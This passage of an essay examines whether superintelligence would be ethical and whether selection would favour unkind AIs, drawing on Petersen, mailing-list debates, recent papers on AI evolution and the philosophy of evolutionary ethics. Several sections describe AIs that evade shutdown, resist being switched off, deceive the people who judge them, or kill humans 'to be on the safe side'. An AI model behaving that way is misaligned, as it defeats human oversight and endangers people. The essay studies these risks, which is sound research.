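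A perfect recogniser would remove that problem, but happiness may not be all we want. The machine might keep everyone in drugged bliss. Hibbard could add freedom to the machine's goals, and then friendship and truth, but this brings back Yudkowsky's problem of the 235 missing parts.

Goertzel thought the problem was giving an AI goals that were too specific to humans. His 2004 essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* proposed the very general values of joy, growth and choice instead. He expected such abstract principles to survive an AI's repeated redesign of itself better than an instruction to look after one species. This resembles Yudkowsky's old claim that rational goals are more stable than arbitrary ones, but it depends less on moral realism, because Goertzel was willing to choose the values himself.

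Abstract goals may not be more stable. If goal-content integrity holds, an AI that wants to protect humans has as much reason to keep that goal as one that wants to promote joy. Abstract goals may drift more easily, because the AI has to decide what they mean, and a small change in what counts as growth could have very large effects. They also protect humans less. A superintelligence might find that other beings feel more joy and grow faster than we do. Only the value of choice would then protect us, and only if the AI respected our choices rather than just trying to increase the total amount of choosing.

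### Petersen's case for a superethical superintelligence

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that this need for interpretation could make a superintelligence moral. He starts from principles that Bostrom accepts and uses the paperclip maker as his example.

He points out that even the goal "maximise paperclips" is vague. Do staples count? What about paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap in use? Is something still a paperclip if the machine has left no paper to clip and no people to use it? Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so a superintelligence with any fairly complex goal will have to learn what that goal is.

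This runs into a problem that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its final goal for a reason, that reason seems to come from a deeper goal, which was its real final goal. If it has no reason, it has changed without learning anything. When Scrooge comes to value company over money, we think he has learned something about what he wants. Petersen's answer is that he learned it by making his beliefs and desires more coherent. A machine could do the same without having a further goal to measure the result against.

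Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics:

1. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, knows that she will want to cancel when the day comes, and has to hire thugs to drag her there. She is at war with herself.
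2. Software can copy, split and merge, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a distinct descendant that carries on its goals.
3. The same connection runs backwards. The machine aims its successors at its goals, and can see that its makers aimed it at theirs. It will therefore ask why they wanted paperclips, and make only useful ones.
4. There is no sharp line between its makers' goals and everyone else's, so it will look for the best fit among the goals of all. Petersen thinks that this plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning, and that it comes close to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

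The argument has three strengths. It explains how a mind could reason about its final goals, which the simple planner can't do. It doesn't rely on a moral truth that every intelligence can see. It also applies to the kind of complicated goals people would probably want to give an AI.

The third step is the weakest. A machine has a reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then achieve what it wants now. But this gives it no reason to adopt its makers' goals. A woman whose parents raised her to take over the family farm can know exactly what they hoped for and why, and still become a dentist without being inconsistent. The machine will respect its makers' intentions only if doing what they meant is already one of its goals. Yudkowsky tried to design an AI with that goal in 2001.

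A goal can also be complicated without being open to interpretation. Hibbard's recogniser of happiness might contain millions of numbers that no programmer wrote by hand, but it would still give every outcome a definite score. A machine could maximise that score without working out what anyone meant by happiness. Coherence wouldn't necessarily make the machine kind either. Petersen himself cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

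Petersen admits one large exception. Programmers might describe a standard paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and the simple goal of making as many as possible might be enough for a superintelligence. In that case, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". Yudkowsky's summary of the orthogonality thesis covers exactly this case, since it refers to "any compact goal".

He estimated a roughly 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical. He explained that each of his claims was plausible but that all of them together were much less so. If six independent claims each had an 82% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about 30%. He thought this figure was high enough to affect how much money people should spend on AI safety rather than on, for example, hunger. But it leaves a 70% chance that a superintelligence will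 not automatically be good, and he agreed with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

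## Whether competition and selection would go on among superintelligences

Petersen and Bostrom both reasoned about a single superintelligence that gets its goals from its designers or works them out by reflection. If there were many superintelligences with different goals, any goals that helped their owners multiply might become the most common, even though nobody chose them. Whether this would happen doesn't depend on whether anyone would welcome it.

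Allsop had hoped that intelligence would end competition. On 6 September 2000, Weisgerber told him that "escaping from evolution is tricky", because replication, mutation and limited resources together always produce evolution. He considered this mathematics rather than a law of physics, so it would hold for minds made of anything. His answer to Allsop's picture of universal sharing was "You are lunch." Minds that redesign themselves, he argued, only replace one kind of mutation with another. And if a population gives up replicating, the first member to regain the ability "will steamroller the statics". That member doesn't have to copy itself, since something else can do the copying.

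His list omits two conditions for selection. Descendants have to inherit the differences between agents, and those differences have to affect how fast the agents multiply. Competition alone isn't enough either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates competitive pressure from selection pressure because agents can compete even when they have no way to adapt. Two chess programs, for example, could play each other indefinitely without either changing.

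Weisgerber was right that self-redesign produces variation, but a mind's goals need not vary. If a mind rewrites its planning methods a thousand times and checks each time that its goal is intact, its skill will vary a lot while its goal stays the same.

### One winner, then many kinds

Leitl expected competition to stop briefly and then start again. He thought one self-improving AI would pass through a "diversity bottleneck" and wipe out its rivals. "Only then it radiates," he wrote on 27 September, using the biologists' term for one ancestral species splitting into many.

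Later that day Leitl explained how. The first AI in the network would spread mutated copies of itself everywhere, as a computer worm does. Copying a program is much faster than building a computer, so the copies would run short of hardware at once and compete for it, and the less fit would be deleted, sent to "the great bit bucket in the sky". For example, with invented numbers, if the copies doubled every minute, a single program would fill a network with room for a million copies in 20 minutes, faster than any factory could add computers.

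Yudkowsky had already asked what supergoal would make this splitting a useful subgoal. He argued that splitting wouldn't help an AI to be friendly, to survive, to be happy or to maximise anything inside or outside itself, so an AI would split only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify "at the expense of its own welfare". Yudkowsky's side had often accused Molloy of anthropomorphism, and Molloy enjoyed making the same charge against Leitl, because Leitl's AI would reproduce sexually.

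Yudkowsky has a good argument that an AI would not deliberately split into copies with different goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would make more of them if its copies shared that goal, so it would copy itself as accurately as it could. But in Leitl's scenario, diversity can arise even if the AI doesn't aim for it. Tumours grow in a body of cooperating cells because a cell that no longer limits its own division multiplies even if this harms the body. Whether competition and selection would go on therefore depends on how accurately the winning AI copies itself and how fast it can destroy faulty copies.

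Leitl also described a bleaker version in which many rogue AIs improve rapidly by competing with each other and evading people's attempts to shut them down. He expected them to kill everyone "just to be on the safe side", and said he would do the same in their place. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked why they would bother, since they would soon be too advanced for humans to kill. She added that humans would have useful knowledge for quite a while, and that logic didn't rule out compassion. Her first point doesn't fully answer Leitl's, because he expected the killing to happen earlier, while humans could still shut the AIs down.

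### Evolution against the singleton

Leitl and Yudkowsky had argued about much of this in 1998, when Yudkowsky said he couldn't believe in a Singularity made up of separate individuals. Leitl asked whether he meant that evolution would no longer exist. Yudkowsky replied by listing what he thought each of them was assuming. By his account, Leitl assumed there would be many entities with conflicting goals, some of them trying to destroy or consume others. Leitl also assumed that evolution is nearly always the best way to produce something robust, and that anything designed by intelligence is fragile because the failure of one part destroys the whole. Yudkowsky assumed that goals converge on objective values, leaving nothing to compete over. He thought human designs are fragile only because human designers are slow and can attend to only one thing at a time, and that superintelligences "can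 walk all over evolution".

Yudkowsky doubted that evolution and singletons were compatible. Leitl thought this counted against singletons ("The worse for the singletons, then"), while Yudkowsky thought it counted against evolution ("The worse for evolution").

Leitl pointed out that humans are intelligent and still don't control bacteria or cockroaches, and that humanity hasn't turned into "homogenous monocultured Eliezers set into nice rows". He argued that in a civilisation of identical clones, part of one clone might "grow frisky" and spread quickly through the rest. Yudkowsky accepted that errors might occasionally produce a voracious subprocess, but thought defending against it would take few resources. He claimed that the complexity of accidental attacks grows only as the logarithm of computing power, so the necessary defence grows just as slowly.

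He didn't derive this, but blind search behaves roughly this way. Someone who tries *N* random programs can expect to find a particular program about log₂ *N* bits long. That is about 100 bits with 10³⁰ tries and about 133 bits with 10⁴⁰, so ten billion times as many tries makes the attack only a third longer.

But natural selection, unlike a blind search, keeps each small improvement and builds on it, which is how it produced eyes and immune systems. Yudkowsky's logarithm therefore holds only while the defences destroy every rogue process before it can leave descendants. He also set aside deliberate attacks. He expected none because he believed that goals would converge, a belief he later gave up.

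### Seven conditions for selection

By January 2004 Yudkowsky needed an argument that didn't rely on moral convergence. Perry Metzger, a member of SL4, had said that when resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics, getting rid of selection is like "trying to get rid of gravitation". Yudkowsky replied by listing seven conditions that must all hold before there is "a noticeable amount of selection pressure". Metzger went through the list line by line on 4 January.

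| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Limited resources | None needed, since he had named this condition himself |
| Frequent death, which frees up resources | Many single-celled species have no appreciable limit on their lifespan and still evolve. Death will stay frequent anyway, especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones |
| Several competing phenotypes (sets of observable traits) with heritable characteristics | Any change at all creates more than one class of competitor |
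| Substantial variation in those characteristics | A little is enough to start with, and more will arise. Even different experiences can give one entity an advantage |
| Substantial variation in reproductive fitness | Slight advantages add up to large changes, through a "compound interest effect" |
| A correlation between heritable characteristics and fitness | This is crucial for DNA but probably less of an issue for entities that design their descendants |
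| Many generations | People have produced astounding changes in animals in about six to twelve generations, as in Russian experiments on domestication |

Metzger was right that fitness advantages compound like interest. If one variant multiplies 1% faster than another, it grows from half the population to 99% of it in about 460 generations. With a 10% advantage, it takes about 48. A small difference in fitness therefore only makes selection slower.

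His answer about death is weaker. Bacteria may have no fixed lifespan, but they starve and get eaten in enormous numbers. His answer about correlation fails because selection can't occur if nothing an entity inherits affects how fast it multiplies, however it makes its descendants. The Russian breeders chose which animals would mate, so their results show how fast deliberate selection can work rather than how fast natural selection does.

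Yudkowsky added that natural selection uses up the variation it depends on, and that intelligence is a vastly faster way to improve a design. Metzger answered the first point by citing the billions of species he saw in the world. He answered the second by saying that companies, societies and investment strategies evolve even though intelligent people direct them. He thought intelligence would guide much of the design of future minds, but competition would still determine which designs did well.

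### How a small cost adds up

An invented example makes it easier to see what each side has to assume. Two kinds of agent start with equal numbers. The unkind ones put everything into growth and double each cycle. The kind ones spend a little on humans and grow 1.9-fold. After *n* cycles the kind agents' share of the population is

0.95ⁿ / (1 + 0.95ⁿ),

because 1.9 / 2 = 0.95. This is about 37% after 10 cycles and 7% after 50. After 100 cycles, 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, and the kind agents make up about 0.6% of the population. Nobody has attacked them, and there are vastly more of them than at the start. But if influence depends on numbers, they no longer have much. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explored dystopian outcomes of freewheeling evolution.

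Leitl and Metzger would accept every step of this argument. Yudkowsky would reject its premise that separate kinds of agent are free to grow at different rates. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could spend 5% or even 50% of its resources on humans and still be in charge, but it would be just as secure if it were unkind.

Exact copying helps only if every agent is kind at the start, because it also preserves any unkind agents, and the kind share then falls just as before. If all the agents start out kind but one copy in a million turns out unkind, the unkind share is about 0.3% after 100 cycles, 35% after 200 and 99% after 300. Computers can check a copy far more reliably than that, which supports Yudkowsky. But a mind that redesigns itself isn't just making copies, and checking that a cleverer successor still has the same goals is much harder than checking that two files match.

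Enforced rules can reverse the result. If inspectors destroy 10% of the unkind agents each cycle, their numbers grow only 1.8-fold per cycle, and after 100 cycles they make up less than 0.5% of the population. In this example, inspectors have to destroy just over 5% per cycle for the unkind agents' share to shrink. The inspections also have to continue, and the agents best at hiding will leave the most descendants.

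The example also assumes that growth continues for 100 cycles. A one-kilogram machine that doubled 100 times would weigh nearly two-thirds as much as the Sun. If the agents ran out of material after 20 cycles and none of them ever died, the kind ones would permanently make up about 26% of the population. This is why Yudkowsky included frequent death. Kindness might also slow growth by much less than 5%. If it slowed growth by only a billionth, the kind agents would need 4.6 billion cycles to fall from half the population to 1%.

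Biologists have a general formula for all this, the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses as his starting point. In words, it says that

*change in a trait's average* = *effect of selection* + *effect of changes between parents and offspring*.

The first term is the covariance between the trait and relative growth, which is zero if the trait makes no difference to growth. In the first cycle of the example, it lowers the kind share by about 1.3 percentage points. The second term was zero there because every agent's descendants were as kind as the agent itself. Suppose instead that 3% of the unkind agents' descendants in each cycle turn out kind, perhaps because their designers have thought harder about ethics. The kind share then rises and settles at 60%, even though kindness still slows growth. Weisgerber was therefore right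 to call evolution mathematics, but the mathematics doesn't determine which term is larger, and that was what his side and Yudkowsky really disagreed about.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, brought the argument back to prominence in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which applied it to the present market for AI instead of the far future. Hendrycks argued that natural selection needs only three conditions, and that AI systems meet them: they vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more widely than others. Companies and armies under pressure from rivals will adopt whatever works best. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will usually do better. An AI that is awkward to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. The AIs don't have to intend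 any of this, and humans do the copying. Weisgerber had allowed for that possibility when he wrote that self-replication wasn't necessary.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. Wolves evolved without anyone directing the process, while people bred dogs for the traits they wanted. On this view AI systems are more like dogs, since companies, customers and regulators mostly want them to be obedient and helpful.

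*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, draws a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. One of its examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, and then parasites of those parasites.

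Müller and his colleagues think that current methods are moving towards the ecosystem end, and cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose coding agents rewrite themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that humans still chose the coding tests that decide which agents have offspring. He also disputes their claim that domestication offers false comfort. They had argued that farmers select cows for milk, which doesn't affect who controls the cow, while people select AIs for cognitive ability, which is what gives humans control over other species. Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so its obedience is weak evidence about a system that can write software, spend money and persuade people.

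Boudry has a better argument about markets. Müller and his colleagues say that when anyone can copy and modify a model, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that such breeders produced the variety of dogs. If somebody breeds an AI for fraud, the harm comes from a human purpose and not from blind evolution. He is right about who deserves the blame, but his argument is less helpful for predicting what AIs will be like, because breeders also change traits they aren't thinking about.

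All of them agree that an AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks it will plausibly happen one day. He agrees with Müller and his colleagues that trying to stamp out such systems would favour the ones best at evading control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AIs help to hunt the wild ones. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill off all their prey. But a parasite that kills every host dies too, and a superintelligence wouldn't need humans in that way. Boudry acknowledges that humans are an exception, having driven several species of large animals to extinction. He argues that this was a contest between a clever species and some stupid ones, whereas wild AIs would face obedient AIs, so his optimism depends on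 the obedient AIs keeping up and staying obedient.

In *Reply to Boudry*, their answer to a commentary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In a notice, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutes behind the work, describes their main recommendation as "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be the kind of enforced rule that reverses the growth example. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that nobody can apply such a rule without a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve. They propose examining the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

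### Selection in a small market

People can now test selection among AI systems. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty agents in a market for arithmetic. All ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

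In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In a second, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The model then rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent with the rewritten prompt took the bankrupt agent's place. In a third, neutral version, there was no money, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

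| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market because the model gets these sums right mainly when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Nobody penalised accuracy itself. The agents couldn't have been scheming, because they didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory. In eight of the market's ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

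The neutral version matters because rewriting a prompt can change behaviour without any selection. Accuracy drifted upwards in that version, though not by a statistically significant amount. Comparing the last rounds, Pilgrim and colleagues could attribute both changes in the token market to selection, but in the other setting they could attribute only the rise in accuracy to it.

The results bear on two of Yudkowsky's conditions. In the token market about 50 agents were replaced per run, so the population turned over only about two and a half times. Selection this harsh doesn't need many generations. It also doesn't need agents that want to diversify, because the experimenters did the copying. But they also designed the rules and deliberately chose two traits they knew were linked. The experiment shows that a market can destroy a valuable trait that nobody meant to remove. It can't show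 how often real markets do this, or whether a superintelligence would allow it.

If kindness to humans takes time or money and customers pay only for cheap results, it could decline as accuracy did in the second market. Deception could spread. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents that competed for bids and could revise their own strategies drifted towards deceiving others, even where honest strategies remained viable. Deceptive strategies carried over better from one task to another, and the agents increasingly justified or denied what they were doing. The individual agents changed without the births and deaths in Metzger's argument, but competition pushed them in the direction Hendrycks feared.

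Harris studies the same danger mathematically. In his model, AIs design their successors, and a design's fitness is the amount of computing power humans give it. A design can differ completely from its parent, so average fitness need not rise and can even fall to zero. Harris then adds an assumption he calls locking, that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy of itself that can only produce more exact copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, almost all the AIs end up with the highest fitness the population can reach. Yudkowsky could have cited exact copying as a barrier to selection, but in this model it guarantees that selection succeeds.

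That is good news only if humans give computing power to the right designs. Suppose a design's score is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at fooling the people who judge it. If the two can vary independently, selection will maximize both. For example, if an honest system scores 10 points, it loses to an equally useful one that gains 5 more by deception. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective tests, which would remove the reward for fooling people, though systems might still learn to exploit the tests. It is hard to see what objective test would measure kindness. Harris's model also leaves out communication and strategy among the AIs, so it can't represent a group of them agreeing to enforce rules, or one of them becoming a singleton.

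## Evolution as a guide to what is good

Even if selection did go on among superintelligences, that wouldn't tell anyone whether to welcome the result. People who thought about the future in evolutionary terms often ran four claims together:

- What survives is better than what it displaces.
- Evolution tends to produce more valuable beings.
- Evolution will inevitably replace humanity, so nobody is to blame for the replacement.
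- Morality came from evolution and takes its authority from it.

These are separate claims. For instance, evolution might tend to produce more valuable beings over a billion years even if a particular survivor is much worse than its victim. Each claim needs a moral premise, which people rarely state.

### Hume, Spencer and Moore

Hume, in *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a paragraph of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), complained about every system of morality he had read. Each writer would begin by saying what *is* the case about God or human affairs, then suddenly switch to what people *ought* to do. Hume thought this change mattered a great deal, because "ought" expresses something new that the writer needs to justify. Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, calls this one of the most talked-about paragraphs in the book. Philosophers still disagree about whether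 Hume thought the step was impossible or only in need of a defence.

The usual lesson is the is-ought gap, which means that no moral conclusion follows from facts without a moral premise. "These mushrooms will kill your guests" doesn't imply that you shouldn't serve them unless you add "you shouldn't kill your guests", which is too obvious to mention. When somebody argues from evolution to ethics, the missing premise is usually far from obvious, so it helps to write it down. The gap doesn't make facts irrelevant to ethics or show that morality is empty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, Hume himself derived moral distinctions from the approval and disapproval people feel when they consider someone's character or actions.

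Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", based a system of ethics on evolution. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he treated conduct as something that evolves. The simplest creatures move more or less at random and soon get eaten. More evolved animals adjust their actions to ends, so they live longer and raise more young. The most evolved conduct lets people live full lives without preventing others from doing the same. Spencer held that we call more evolved conduct good and less evolved conduct bad.

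Spencer's stated moral premise was that life is worth having only if it brings more pleasure than pain. This makes his theory a kind of utilitarianism in which evolution leads to happiness, so it depends on whether more evolved conduct makes people happier. He was confident that it does, because he expected humans to adapt to peaceful society until doing right came naturally.

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked Spencer in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for writing as if "more evolved" and "better" meant the same thing, though he accepted that Spencer sometimes argued from pleasure. Moore thought it was a mistake to define "good" by any natural property, and called this the naturalistic fallacy. Philosophers now call his argument against such definitions the open question argument. If "good" simply meant "more evolved", then "this is more evolved, but is it good?" would be as silly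 a question as "he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" The first question isn't silly, so "good" and "more evolved" don't mean the same thing.

It is easy to confuse this with Hume's point. Consider a very short argument:

1. Superintelligent machines are more evolved than humans.
2. So superintelligent machines are better than humans.

Hume's point is that the conclusion that the machines are better doesn't follow without another premise, such as "whatever is more evolved is better". A defender could reply that "better" just means "more evolved". That definition would make the argument valid, but Moore rejects it. Even if we accept it, the conclusion means only that the machines are more evolved, which gives nobody a reason to make way for them.

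Moore's test has a well-known weakness. It can show that two expressions differ in meaning, but it can't rule out that goodness is some natural property we haven't yet identified. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and anyone who identifies goodness with evolutionary success would need evidence for that claim too.

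### Whether what survives is better

In *Social Statics* (1851), Spencer came close to saying that survival shows merit. Of people who weren't "sufficiently complete to live", he wrote that "they die, and it is best they should die", although he approved of private charity that softened the process. Applied to superintelligence, the argument would run:

1. Superintelligences will outlast humans.
2. Whatever outlasts its rivals is better than they are.
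3. So superintelligences are better than humans.

Bostrom thought that few people would defend this openly, but that something like it might survive "in the dark corners of some minds", perhaps as deference to the natural order. His counterexample is a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than us, but that outcome wouldn't be good. This refutes the second premise as it stands. A defender could limit the premise to intelligent survivors, but he would then be praising intelligence, which he could do without mentioning survival.

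The word "fittest" makes the premise sound better than it is. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, made this point in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He said the fittest organisms are simply those that suit the conditions, and if our hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. The change in climate wouldn't make the lichens better than the oaks they replaced. Elsewhere, Huxley said that anyone who thinks nature is right to remove the weak "must rank medicine among the black arts".

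Yudkowsky explained why selection is a poor guide to what is good in a 2007 essay, *An Alien God*. Foxes look designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look designed to escape from foxes. He pointed out that nobody designs a toaster with one part that sends electricity to the coils and another that stops it. No single mind planned foxes and rabbits. A gene spreads if it causes more copies of itself to exist, whether or not the animals that carry it suffer.

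Richard Dawkins had earlier imagined a gene that tranquillises a gazelle just as a predator delivers the killing bite. It would spare gazelles a lot of agony, but a gazelle that is about to die won't have more offspring, so selection doesn't favour the gene. Selection can produce kindness, as it has in parents, because children are more likely to survive if somebody cares for them. But it does so only where kindness helps genes spread, so we can learn very little about whether something is good from the fact that selection favoured it.

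### The Panglossian view

It is more plausible that evolution tends to produce valuable beings over a very long time. Bostrom called this the Panglossian view, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. One can write it out as follows:

1. Evolution has led from simple cells to creatures that think, feel and cooperate on a huge scale.
2. This trend will continue.
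3. Beings with more of these qualities are more valuable.
4. So evolution will produce beings more valuable than we are.

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall came close to this view. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, he wrote that a process in the universe allows the ignorant to produce the wise and the amoral to produce the moral, and that we are "a step on the way up".

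Bostrom had been working on his reply since 2001 and announced on SL4 in the autumn of 2004 that the paper was finished. He accepted that the past shows something worth calling progress, but gave two reasons not to assume it would continue.

The first is that we may just have been lucky. Suppose that life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. Anyone who wonders about the history of life must still live on one of the other 0.1%. We should therefore expect to see a long record of success in our own past, even if such success is extremely rare. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence is filtered by the need for someone to be there to observe it.

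For example, a hopeful hypothesis might be that 90% of planets with life eventually produce intelligent observers, and a gloomy one that only 0.1% do. An astronomer who picked a planet with life at random would be 900 times more likely to find intelligent observers there if the hopeful hypothesis were true (0.9 / 0.001), so finding them would be strong evidence for it. But we didn't pick the Earth at random. Given that we exist to look, the chance of finding intelligent life on our own planet is 1 on both hypotheses, so finding it doesn't change the odds between them.

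This calculation assumes there are enough planets that observers would exist somewhere under either hypothesis. Some philosophers think our existence favours hypotheses with more observers, which would restore some of the optimist's evidence. The effect also doesn't obviously apply to recent history. We could have existed and wondered about progress in a world where nobody had learned to prevent smallpox, so the improvements of the past few centuries are better evidence than the rise of intelligent life, though they cover a short period.

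Bostrom's second reason is that a trend that has been good so far may turn bad. This applies even if the rise of intelligence was nearly inevitable. He described two futures in which evolution continues "upward" but removes what we value, setting aside sudden catastrophes and cases in which life becomes simpler.

In the first, people copy their minds into computers and then make many copies of these "uploads". Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and to connect modules from different minds. Uploads begin by renting specialist modules for arithmetic, then buy in language and eventually decisions about their personal lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient, and the others outcompete them. The resulting society could be enormously rich and more intricate than anything that exists today, but contain no conscious beings. Bostrom objected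 that "there would be nobody there to benefit". He had no objection to machines replacing biological humans if the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered.

In the second future, the workers are still conscious but never stop working. They do dull, repetitive tasks, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of economic output. Jokes, love, music and sport have disappeared, because those who spent time on them fell behind.

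In both futures, organisation becomes more complex, which continues one part of the trend in the first premise, but most of the value is gone. The Panglossian view works only if complexity and value rise together, as they mostly have so far.

Bostrom argued that this may be temporary, because human desires no longer match what selection rewards. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations, which depends on people wanting few children and on children taking years to grow up. Uploads could copy themselves almost at once. Even a civilisation that expanded into space at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time. Between year 1 and year 100, that rate would rise 10,000-fold, while a population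 that doubled every year would grow about 6 × 10²⁹-fold. Without limits on copying, most uploads would end up with barely enough to live on and nothing to spend on hobbies.

Bostrom doubted the optimistic idea that art and play would survive as advertisements, as the peacock's tail does. Only a healthy peacock can grow such a tail, so weaker birds can't fake the signal. His first reason was that many such displays exist to attract mates, which software doesn't need. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would guarantee its quality using fewer resources than a symphony takes. Third, some displays are worthless in themselves. He gave the example of Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest who publicly destroyed great amounts of their own wealth to compete with each other.

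In an October 2004 reply on SL4, Michael Wilson said he thought a mind without subjective experience would always be more efficient than one with it. He gave no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether it is true. Bostrom needed only the weaker claim that we have no good reason to be confident that minds with experience will stay competitive. Another member, Sebastian Hagen, said he might turn himself into the all-work kind of mind soon after uploading. He asked what right we had to call a society morally insignificant when we couldn't understand it. Wilson answered that inefficiency only makes things take longer, and asked "what's the hurry?" once somebody has dealt with the competition.

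Hagen had found the moral premise in Bostrom's own argument, which is that a world without conscious beings contains nothing that matters for its own sake. Most people would accept this, but they don't learn it from evolution, and no fact about which minds outcompete others could confirm or refute it.

Bostrom also thought it would be a disaster if conscious, leisure-loving minds did not decline in number but held an ever smaller share of the world's resources, because others would use those resources for nothing worthwhile. This also assumes that failing to create good lives is a loss comparable to destroying them. Someone who rejects that assumption could be content with a small, secure and happy community.

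He proposed changing what selection rewards. Careful copying wouldn't be enough, because minds change as they learn and some people alive today would willingly give up leisure to get ahead. Governments could instead tax the outsourcing of mental abilities and subsidise minds that keep them. He didn't trust markets to do this, partly because of the free-rider problem. A million people might want conscious beings to exist in the distant future, but each knows her contribution will make almost no difference, so nobody pays. He concluded that only a singleton could keep up such a policy without losing to less scrupulous rivals, though he conceded that it might turn into a permanent global tyranny. He didn't claim that either bleak future was likely, and asked only that people stop assuming evolution would be good for them.

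### Whether inevitability removes blame

Hall was sure that evolution would apply to AIs "whether or not we want them to". Moravec, too, treated our replacement by machines as the natural course of events. From there it is a short step to a third argument:

1. Evolution will replace humans with machines whatever anyone does.
2. Nobody is to blame for bringing about something that would have happened anyway.
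3. So nobody who builds the machines is to blame.

Bostrom disputed the first premise, arguing that no fundamental principle prevents people from steering evolution if they act together. But the argument he was disputing would fail even if he were wrong, because people can be blamed for causing something that would have happened anyway. We blame poisoners even though their victims would have died eventually. If two arsonists independently set fire to the same house, neither is excused because the other would have burned it down.

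The second premise is easily mistaken for a true one, that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the replacement were unstoppable, we couldn't blame a bystander for failing to stop it. But someone building it could decline to take part, and might delay the outcome or make it less harmful. With eight billion people alive, a one-year delay would add up to eight billion years of life.

Believing that the machines are inevitable can also help to make them so. If every company thinks that another will build them anyway, each may go ahead, even if none would have done so alone. The cause would then be a failure to coordinate, which people can sometimes fix, rather than a law of nature. Hall saw inevitability as a reason to build AIs with a conscience before others built them without one, not as an excuse.

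### Where morality came from

Huxley's lecture drew an immediate objection. On 27 May 1893, The Spectator argued that evolution is as much at work in producing moral laws as in shaping the beak of the falcon and the teeth of the wolf. How, then, could Huxley set morality against evolution? A stronger version of this thought gives evolution authority over ethics:

1. Evolution gave humans their moral sense.
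2. Whatever gives us our moral sense has authority over what is right.
3. So we should follow evolution.

Huxley accepted that our moral feelings had evolved, but said that the immoral ones had too, and that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. In the lecture, reprinted in *Evolution and ethics and other essays*, he said that evolution may explain how both tendencies arose, but can't give us any better reason for preferring good to evil than we had before. He compared this to our sense of beauty, whose evolution we may one day understand without finding a landscape any more or less beautiful.

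Arithmetic is another useful comparison. Natural selection presumably gave us the brains we do sums with, but we don't check whether 7 × 8 is 56 by asking whether the answer helps us reproduce.

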